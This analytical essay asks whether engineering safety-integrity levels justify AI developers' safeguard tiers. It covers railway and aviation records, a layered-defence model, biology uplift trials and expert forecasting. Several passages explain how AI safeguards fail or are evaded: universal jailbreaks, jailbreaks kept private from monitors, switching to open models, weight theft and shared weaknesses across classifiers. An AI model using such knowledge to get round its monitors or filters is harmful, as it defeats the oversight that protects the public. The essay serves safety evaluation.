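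SILs limit unsafe failures, though, and most of those do not cause an accident. A signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near, or the driver may notice the danger in time. Railway companies do not publish these failures and probably miss some of them. Short therefore used a ratio from a related problem, trains that pass a red signal. Between 1992 and 2001, trains in Great Britain passed red signals in a potentially dangerous way just over 200 times a year and caused four accidents in total, or about one per 500 signals passed. He allowed for 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident and rounded the accident rate to one per billion hours. This gives a limit between one unsafe failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours, which is the SIL 2 band.

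The result is an upper limit, and it is high mainly because Short could find data for only part of the equipment in use. If he had found ten times as many accident-free hours for the same equipment, the limit would have been ten times lower. The result therefore doesn't show that SIL 4 equipment performs like SIL 2 equipment.

Short's other evidence leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. He knew of "two or three" unsafe failures from first-hand accounts, depending on whether one counts an incident during testing before the equipment entered service. If those were the only ones in 710 million hours, the rate would be three or four per billion hours, well within SIL 4. If there were 500, as the ratio suggests, the rate would be about 700 per billion. The ratio may not transfer well either, since a driver who sees a false green has less reason to brake than one who has just passed a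 red. More of the failures would then end in accidents, so a record without accidents would imply fewer failures.

Short also estimated what fuller data might show. He doubled the interlocking hours and assumed 25 trackside control units and 25 axle counters (devices that detect whether a section of track is clear) for every interlocking. These assumptions raise the total to about 42 billion hours and lower the limit to about one unsafe failure in 100 million hours, at the boundary of SIL 4. About 98% of those hours are assumed, and Short calls the result a conjecture that needs more data.

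Even complete data of this kind would leave the ordering claim untested, because Short studied only SIL 4 equipment. It would also be hard to credit the standards with the result, because some of the interlockings are older than the European standards. Short included them because he thinks the standards only codified existing good practice. That is a fair reason to count them, but it means the same engineers might have achieved the same record without any levels.

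### The appeal to aviation

Defenders of process-based levels are proudest of aviation's record. Daniels and Tudor write that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service by then. Daniels and Tudor conclude that meeting the standard's objectives has been enough to address the software side of aircraft certification.

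There is less numerical evidence. Both Short and Habli and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Shooman, who analysed US Federal Aviation Administration databases and found evidence of fewer than one failure in 10 million hours for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. That rate is excellent, but it is a hundred times higher than one failure in a billion hours, and it came from operating experience that did not exist when the software needed approval. Short remarks that such studies are hard to find.

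The record is also limited to software that failed to meet its requirements, so it leaves out cases where the requirements themselves were dangerous. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software, as specified, delayed the braking systems until both main wheels had registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor themselves call requirements the weak link. The distinction is fair to DO-178B, which is meant to check software against its requirements, but passengers' safety also depends on whether those requirements are safe.

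Graydon and Holloway explain in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that even a perfect record would not show that a standard works, because the record may be due to something else, such as developers who take great care. The two NASA researchers had organised a workshop on the question in 2014, and several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

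No one has measured the correlation accurately either. Many systems have not run long enough to show how often very rare events happen. Developers may have followed different versions of a standard, and there are anecdotes about lenient assessors. A standard might also suit older systems better than new ones with more complex software or more autonomy.

Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for a standard to "work". Graydon and Holloway sort the workshop's answers into four:

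1. It limits the uncertainty in a claim about how the software behaves or how safe the system is.
2. It makes developers less likely to make particular mistakes, or more likely to catch them, especially common or serious ones.
3. It makes developers more competent, by teaching good practice or by keeping incompetent firms out.
4. It gives certifiers a tool for demanding improvements or blocking unsafe systems.

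Someone could infer from a level how much risk remains only if the standard limits uncertainty, and Graydon and Holloway think too little is known to say whether any standard does. A standard could succeed in the other ways without anybody knowing the failure rate. For instance, if assessors can recognise an unsafe design, the power to refuse a certificate may save lives even though the level on the certificate means little.

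Comparing dangerous faults in software built to different safety integrity levels could help show whether standards work better at higher levels. McDermid was still proposing to investigate this question at the 2014 workshop, 13 years after he had asked for the evidence. Most of the data belong to private companies, which may fear lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage if they release them.

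### What carries over to AI

Engineers and regulators have used safety integrity levels (SILs) for decades without knowing the failure rate at each level. Some industries that did so have good safety records, but this does not show that higher levels caused those records, or that systems at any level meet the failure rate stated for it. An AI developer can reasonably cite SILs as a reason to adopt tiers before there are outcome data, but citing them as evidence that a tier reduces risk by a known amount would repeat the false argument that Redmill warned about.

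Engineers have been trying to distinguish the target from what is achieved. Bishop proposed separate terms for them in 2005. IEC 61508 uses the term "systematic capability" for a rating of how suitable a component is for a function at a given SIL, based on the methods its developers used. The rating has no failure rate attached. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the standard's third edition, the revision clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability achieved. Voting on the revision closed in November 2026. AI developers could likewise distinguish the protection a model's capabilities call for from the protection they have evidence of providing.

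Even the modest support that SILs offer weakens in several places when applied to AI:

- SILs are mainly about accidents. Graydon and Holloway note that safety standards have traditionally excluded security, whereas AI safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks.
- Aviation's record is about code that met its requirements. Developers train a language model instead of writing out its behaviour, so no full specification exists against which they could check its answers.
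- A SIL belongs to a defined safety function in a particular setting, and Redmill warns that even a trivial change of use can matter. A general-purpose AI model has millions of uses, many of which its developer did not foresee.
- IEC 61508 prefers protection systems that are separate from the equipment they protect. An external filter fits this description, but a model's trained refusals are part of the model itself.
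- In Bishop's project and on the railways, other protections stopped most dangerous failures from becoming accidents. Nobody has a comparable ratio for failures of AI safeguards.
- The railway standards summed up years of earlier practice with similar equipment. AI developers wrote their tiers while they were still inventing many of the safeguards.
- Aviation authorities can refuse to certify software, whereas OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision about its models.

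AI developers have one advantage over the railways. Short had to guess at the number of unsafe failures because they happened at scattered sites, where perhaps nobody was watching, and the companies kept their records private. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log requests and later search the logs for any its filters missed.

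## Arguing from how a safeguard works

Ladkin distrusted development processes in general, but he trusted mathematical methods that rule out whole classes of error. AI developers can similarly defend their safeguards by explaining how they work. If a filter blocks instructions for making a weapon, fewer people should succeed in making one, and we can see why before any attack happens. This is mechanistic reasoning, in which we use our knowledge of how a safeguard interrupts the steps that lead to harm to infer that it reduces harm.

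### From an attempt to harm

We can write the expected harm from one kind of misuse as a product:

*harm per year* = *A* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × *S*

Here *A* is the number of attempts a year, *S* is the average severity of a successful attempt, and each *p* is the chance that attackers complete a step after completing the earlier ones. For someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon, the steps might be getting useful answers, getting enough of them to finish a plan, making the weapon and using it. Reducing any *p* to a tenth of its value reduces the harm to a tenth, if the other factors stay the same.

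Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the experts the company consulted thought models would contribute mostly to long projects that require repeated conversations. To interrupt such projects, Anthropic concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on many different requests. It did not set out to hide single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

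| Layer | What an attacker needs to do | How the layer gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Use the model with its filters relaxed | Anthropic vets organisations before exempting them from some filtering |
| Real-time classifiers | Get useful answers | Separate models read the conversation and block harmful content |
| Later monitoring | Keep getting answers until the plan is complete | Slower, more accurate systems search past conversations for misuse the filters missed |
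| Rapid response | Reuse a jailbreak that works | Staff retrain the filters against it within days or weeks |
| Weight security | Copy the model and run it without filters | A second person must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data slow down theft |

These layers hinder making or using the weapon only by withholding help that the attacker needed.

Stealing the weights is a separate route to harm, so the harm from stolen models adds to the harm from ordinary misuse. Suppose ordinary misuse causes 10 incidents a year and stolen models cause 4. Filters that stop 90% of ordinary misuse reduce the total from 14 to 5, and even perfect filters leave the 4 caused by stolen models. ASL-3 does not cover theft by state programs that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to what such attackers can already do.

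The layers also depend on each other. Rapid response starts only after someone notices a jailbreak, for instance through monitoring, the rewards Anthropic pays for reports, or a black market. If attackers keep a jailbreak to themselves and the monitors miss it, staff can't respond to it.

### Why a higher tier should do no worse

The best argument for the ordering claim doesn't require failure rates. Anthropic added the ASL-3 protections on top of the ASL-2 ones, so an attack that gets past everything in ASL-3 must also get past everything in ASL-2. The attacks that succeed under ASL-3 are therefore a subset of those that succeed under ASL-2. This holds even for attacks nobody has thought of, and even if all the layers have the same weaknesses.

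This argument shows only that the higher tier is no worse. To show that it is better, a developer has to find an attack that the old safeguards let through and the extra ones stop, which can be done quickly by testing. Anthropic's tests before release suggested that its new classifiers could substantially reduce successful jailbreaks, which is more than enough to show an improvement.

The argument assumes that the model, the older safeguards and the attackers stay the same, but introducing a higher tier can change all of them.

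If a developer treats a higher tier as permission to release a more dangerous model, the extra danger can outweigh the better safeguards. So containment is a reason to prefer ASL-3 to ASL-2 for the same model, but it does not show that a new model under ASL-3 is safer than an old one under ASL-2.

Older safeguards may weaken once staff rely on the new ones. A developer that trusts its filters may put less work into training the model to refuse, or may exempt more customers. A safeguard can also be officially part of the tier but not be running.

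Attackers can switch to another model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models about a technique for removing human material from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 answered, as did four open models, whose weights anyone can download. The biologist gave the best open-model answer 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. This was one harmless question, but an attacker who gets a refusal has the same alternatives. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, with the gap narrowing.

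Some developers already compare their models with the alternatives when they decide on a release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam would give a novice more help than Kimi K3, an already available model, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, but a small trial with no statistically significant result and no laboratory work cannot establish that. The comparison is reasonable, but it lets every developer cite other unprotected models as a reason not to protect its own. Protecting Beam achieves little if Kimi K3 is unprotected, and vice versa.

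When attackers switch to another model, a tier usually becomes less effective but not harmful. Suppose a tier blocks 90 of 100 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Half of the blocked attackers move to an unprotected model, and 80% of those succeed there. Then 10 + 36 = 46 attacks succeed, so the tier has prevented 54 of the 100 attacks, not 90. The higher tier would end up worse than the lower one only if the other model enabled more damaging attacks, or if the attackers who switched included some whom the developer's monitoring would have caught. The second possibility is realistic, because nobody monitors a model that runs on an attacker's own computer.

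### When layers fail together

Developers who want to say how much stronger one tier is than another, as well as which is stronger, need to know how the layers' failures overlap. If three layers each miss 10% of attempts and the misses are independent, 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If instead a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, such as a disguise that works against all three, that cause alone lets through 1% of attempts. The remaining misses, if independent, add about 0.07%, for a total of about 1.1%.

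This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Because of it, eleven times as many attempts get through as the developer expected, even though 90% of each layer's misses are independent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the share of attempts that get through only to 1.01%, while removing the shared cause would bring it below 0.1%.

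Different AI safeguards could fail for the same reason. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic suggested that Claude 3 Haiku could scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the monitors would come from the same family as the models they monitored. The real-time classifiers are also language models, which Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written description of prohibited and permitted uses. At first, they covered only biological weapons. If other layers rely on the same description, a dangerous use missing from it will get past them too.

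In the example, the disguise appears in only 1% of attempts, but that share would rise quickly if someone published it.

Without evidence about how much their misses overlap, three layers that each miss 10% of attempts could together let through anything from 0% to 10%. The rate is 0% if at least one layer always catches what the others miss, and 10% if all three miss the same attempts. Even at 10%, three layers are no worse than one, so the containment argument still holds. To support the size claim, the developer has to attack the whole system at once and count what gets through.

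### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Medicine has a famous example of a mechanistic argument that failed. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which sometimes lead to a fatal loss of rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

Researchers tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, and enrolled only patients whose extra beats the trial drugs could suppress. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs should have prevented deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but there were 43 such deaths in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups. The researchers stopped both drugs early.

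The first step in the chain happened as doctors expected, but patients taking the drugs died at a higher rate. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes the extra deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts, which were missing from the original argument.

The philosopher of medicine Jeremy Howick (2011) nevertheless accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence under two conditions. The known chain from treatment to outcome must have no gaps, and the reasoner must allow for the mechanism's complexity and for the chance that any part of it will not work. The argument for the heart drugs met neither condition, because nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats prevented deaths, and the drugs had other effects on a damaged heart.

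People usually take CAST to show that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's reply that the case does not justify this conclusion, because the drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence. If Holman is right, the case is at least as relevant to AI, since developers usually assess safeguards on products they want to sell.

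Trial results can also mislead when people apply them too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), a review, objects that doctors extended CAST's result to many other heart conditions without data on them. The trial enrolled only people who had survived a heart attack within the previous two years. Deciding which other patients resemble them requires some knowledge of how the drug works, so mechanistic reasoning is still needed when outcome data exist.

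Blocking a request with an AI filter is like suppressing an extra heartbeat. The block prevents harm only if the person needed the answer, cannot get it elsewhere, and then fails or gives up. Red-teamers can test whether the filter blocks requests, but their tests do not cover those other conditions. Howick's condition about gaps is therefore the harder one for developers to meet, though researchers have begun to fill one of the gaps.

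### Does a model's help matter in the laboratory?

Researchers call the extra ability people gain from a model "uplift". If novices gain none, filtering the model's answers cannot prevent attacks by them. Several teams have tested whether novices gain uplift by giving them harmless biology tasks and letting only some of them use AI.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. They had to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Four people with the model and three without it succeeded within two attempts. A difference of one person is no evidence that the model helped or that it didn't, and experts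 had helped participants who got stuck. In an earlier version of the set-up, a different ChatGPT model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic. The trial had eight participants, used a version of Claude, and found no evidence of uplift.

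The largest trial is the one by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a genetic sequence. About half could use models from three companies, with the safety classifiers off:

- **Anthropic:** the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, with Opus 4.1 for the last few days;
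- **Google DeepMind:** the Gemini 2.5 series;
- **OpenAI:** o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series, with GPT-5 from August 7.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models also got further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

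Because the classifiers were turned off, that estimate also limits what a perfect filter could achieve, which is to return people to their success rate with the internet alone. If the true ratio is 1.42, the filter would reduce successes on a typical task by 30%, and if it is 2.62, by 62%. If it is 0.74, the models lowered people's success rate, and filtering them would help attackers.

AI models helped novices much more on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 novices, some of whom had access to models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini Deep Research and Claude Opus 4. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet. Scale AI writes in its summary of the study that the models' refusals did little to keep participants from most of the relevant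 information. This is direct evidence that refusals are a weak layer of protection, and a good reason to add filters around a model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested the apparent explanation for the gap between the computer and laboratory results, that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill people cannot get from text. It used the participants' notebooks and conversations from the 2025 trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, but only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others may have failed because of bad advice from the models, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

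Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial partly supports them, since 55% of the people without models managed to grow human cells, which the organisers had expected novices to find difficult. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes a more worrying conclusion from AISI's internal studies, that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. That is compatible with the 2025 trial, in which a few novices succeeded whether or not they had models.

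The models in the 2025 trial are more than a year old, so its estimate is probably too low for current models. It may also be too low for other users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Even an accurate estimate would cover only one link in the causal chain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

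### Which claims a mechanism can support

Mechanistic reasoning is strong enough to support the ordering claim when the higher tier includes everything in the lower one and the developer applies both to the same model. It is weaker when attackers can easily switch models, and it fails when the higher tier leads to a riskier release. A developer can at least check for these exceptions, since it knows what it released and can test what the alternative models offer.

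Arguing from how a safeguard works cannot support a precise claim about how much harm it prevents, because the errors in each step of the estimate multiply. Suppose the estimate is the product of six factors, each known to within a factor of two. If all the errors point the same way, the product could be wrong by a factor of 64. If they are independent and partly cancel out, it will still typically be wrong by a factor of about five. Failures with a common cause and attackers who switch to another route add further error. This kind of argument can support the claim that a tier stops some attacks that the lower tier lets through, but not the claim that it stops 99% of the harm.

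The way a safeguard works is enough to show that it is sufficient if it completely blocks a step that every attack requires, because no attack can then succeed. A developer that keeps a model on an isolated computer can make this argument about misuse by the public. Once the public can use the model, the safeguards only make some steps less likely. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable then depends on the size of that reduction, which cannot be determined from how the safeguards work. Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 completely blocked any step. It wrote that "no classifier is perfect", and its testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks.

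## Relying on expert judgment

Developers rely on experts to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, because knowing how the safeguard works is not enough to determine this. When a developer sets up a tier, experts may have to judge which safeguards belong in it, how much those safeguards reduce the risk, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Experts are most reliable when choosing safeguards, because an engineer who recommends a filter can soon find out whether it blocks attacks. The committees that wrote the SIL tables also relied on opinion to choose methods, but they had long experience with similar equipment. An estimate that a tier removes 90% of the harm is also either right or wrong, but experts may never find out which. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a value judgment, so a virologist's view on it deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

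### How to score an expert

Experts disagree widely even about conventional safety equipment. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes a panel of twelve experts who estimated how likely a sample system was to fail, heard each other's views and then revised their estimates. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The average estimates of the other nine still spanned two or three orders of magnitude. Two of these experts could therefore have placed the same system two or three safety integrity levels (SILs) apart.

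Someone who has to use such estimates could average them, but then a careless expert counts as much as a good one. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from around 1990, weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers:

1. An analyst writes the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and a set of seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, but the experts do not.
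2. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration. Over many seed questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low number, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high number. If *p*ᵢ are these expected shares and *s*ᵢ the observed ones over *N* questions, the mismatch is 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ). The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck, which the analyst looks up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.
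4. The analyst scores informativeness, since an expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the plausible scale that each interval takes up, the score for a question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ). Narrower ranges score higher.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and averages the remaining experts' probabilities for the target questions using these weights.

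Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, both always give 50 as their middle number.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high numbers | 25 and 75 | 40 and 60 |
| True answers in the four intervals, from lowest to highest | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
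| Product | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Share of the weight | 75% | 25% |

The confident expert is three times as informative, but six true answers fell outside that expert's ranges when only two should have. Suppose the two experts are asked how likely a safeguard tier is to fail to halve the harm. The cautious expert says 30% and the confident one says 2%. A simple average gives 16%, and Cooke's weights give 23%. If ten true answers had fallen outside the confident expert's ranges, five on each side, that expert would have almost no influence on the weighted result.

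### Seed questions for catastrophes

Analysts can write good seed questions about common events, such as how many novices will finish a laboratory task or how many jailbreaks testers will find in a month, but not about AI-enabled catastrophes. So they have to assume that people who predict the common events well will also predict the catastrophes well.

The Forecasting Research Institute used something close to Cooke's method when it asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they were released. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists had the least accurate median, at 40%, and superforecasters had the most accurate, at 16%, though chance could explain some of the gap because the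 groups were small.

The institute scored the forecasters on 12 questions with known answers, for both accuracy and informativeness. It then compared the best 15 with the whole panel on a question that nobody could score: the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
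|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 0.005% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Best 15 on scored questions | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.725% |

Selecting forecasters for skill lowered the median a little. It also narrowed the gap between the quartiles, but only from 200-fold to about 70-fold. So even if skill carries over, the skilled forecasters disagree too much to give a usable figure.

Experts' skill at predicting the trial may not fully carry over to predicting outbreaks. Predicting the trial required a sense of what novices can do in eight weeks with supplies provided. Predicting an outbreak also requires estimating how many people want to cause one, whether the police would stop them, and how the disease would spread. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* mentions a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic which found that experts predicted the UK epidemic more accurately than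 laypeople, but that both groups typically underestimated its impact.

Waiting will not show which forecast is right either, because it would take about 850 years without an outbreak for the evidence to favour a forecast of 0.03% a year over one of 0.3% by ten to one.

### A panel's estimate of what safeguards do

An earlier study from the same institute asked about safeguards directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, and then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had gained certain abilities or that certain protections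 were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If the medians reflect one consistent view, the protections remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 89%. Claims about how much safeguards reduce risk require this kind of estimate. But the protections included closed model weights, defences against jailbreaks, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening would also stop some attackers who never used AI. The 89% therefore applies to the whole policy package, and an AI developer cannot claim it for a safeguard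 tier.

The panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median participant expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Once o3 passed, anyone who accepted the experts' conditional forecast should have raised their risk estimate for 2028 from 0.3% towards 1.5%. Yet the panel of 77 that the institute recruited later in 2025 still gave a median of 0.3% for a slightly broader outcome, and those who answered again after seeing the trial results gave 0.2%. This panel was made up of different people from the earlier one, and some may have decided that the test was a poor guide to real danger. Even so, a developer who had based a tier on the 1.5% figure would have relied on an estimate that a similar panel did not support a few months later.

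The two panels also erred in opposite directions. The earlier panel expected models to take longer to pass a written test than they did, and the later one expected models to help more in a laboratory than they did. A developer therefore can't correct for expert bias by moving every estimate in the same direction.

### From benchmark scores to dollars of damage

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to build complete risk estimates from expert judgments. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how likely a criminal group was to develop working malware with a model's help, if its chance without the model was 25%. The experts considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and assumed each time that the task was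 the hardest the model could solve.

The experts worked in two groups. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining members of one group settled on estimates of 55% to 60%, and the two in the other group both settled on 33%. The first group thought a model that could solve the puzzle would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought skill at self-contained puzzles was a poor guide to the messy work of real attacks. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion, so agreement within a group may partly reflect who happened to be in the conversation.

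SaferAI then expanded the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of completing every step, and the damage per successful attack. This is similar to the step-by-step harm model for biological misuse. Experts estimate how these factors change as AI models solve harder benchmark tasks, and a computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of yearly losses.

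Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of the experts' time. For its model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, SaferAI asked each participant for 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. It approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. For the other eight models, it used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different professional profiles, and had one human expert check the results for implausible values.

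Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for the ransomware model. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Without outcome data, we can't tell which group was closer. In two of the other scenarios, current AI appeared to make attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges they gave, which excluded the most damaging outcomes.

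SaferAI used the IDEA procedure, in which experts estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again. SaferAI then weighted all the experts equally, including one who seems to have overlooked the starting value for a factor and given an inconsistent answer, too low by a factor of three. Cooke's seed questions might have reduced the influence of careless answers.

For safeguard tiers, the larger limitation is that the models assume attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. They estimate how much harm AI adds when safeguards fail or do not exist, which is part of *b*, but not the share *r* that a tier removes. To estimate *r*, the experts would need to do another round of estimates that assumes a particular tier is in force.

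A commenter on SaferAI's later post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, argued that SaferAI should instead ask experts how much damage they expect in a year. Their answers would then allow for the way profitable attacks attract more attackers and push defenders to spend more, which multiplying independent factors leaves out. The commenter added that if experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, the organisers' formula obscures that disagreement. SaferAI conceded that the static models were a serious drawback but replied that experts answering a broad question may each be imagining a different attack. It hopes to use both approaches and check one against the other. That seems right for tiers as well, because detailed estimates help identify which step a safeguard has to block, and direct estimates can reveal what the formula leaves out.

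### The figures in Anthropic's Risk Reports

The graded terms in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, such as "low", are judgments, even though the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", according to Anthropic's policy page. Test results can inform these judgments, but inferring a level of catastrophic risk from them requires somebody's opinion.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To apply Cooke's test to such a judgment, a reader would need to know who made it, what range they gave, and how well they had done on questions with known answers.

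### Objections to expert estimates

A large panel may provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests, because experts read the same papers and train in the same places. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 46 experts' estimates is only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Recruitment can add to the problem. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* cautions that an earlier forecasting tournament chose some of its experts because they studied catastrophic risks, so they did not represent biorisk experts in general. Those experts mostly rated catastrophe as more likely than superforecasters did.

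Cooke's scoring catches shared overconfidence only if it also shows up on the seed questions. It helps even less against conflicts of interest. An employee who wants a model released could answer every seed question honestly, earn a high weight, and then skew the estimate that matters, knowing that nobody will ever score it. Outside experts reduce this problem if the company does not choose them for their views. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

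Precise figures can also make a guess look like a measurement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in each of 18 areas of AI risk, counting losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. If the areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they overlapped completely, it could be as low as 10%. The separate figures therefore leave the overall risk almost undetermined. SaferAI advises against using its own exact numbers for decisions.

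Defenders reply that every tier already contains such an estimate. A company that releases a model because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk has judged how much risk remains, and leaving out the number does not make that judgment more accurate. Others can at least tell when an explicit forecast is wrong. Anyone could see within months that the panel had misjudged AI progress, whereas a company that had only called such progress "unlikely soon" could have argued about what that phrase meant.

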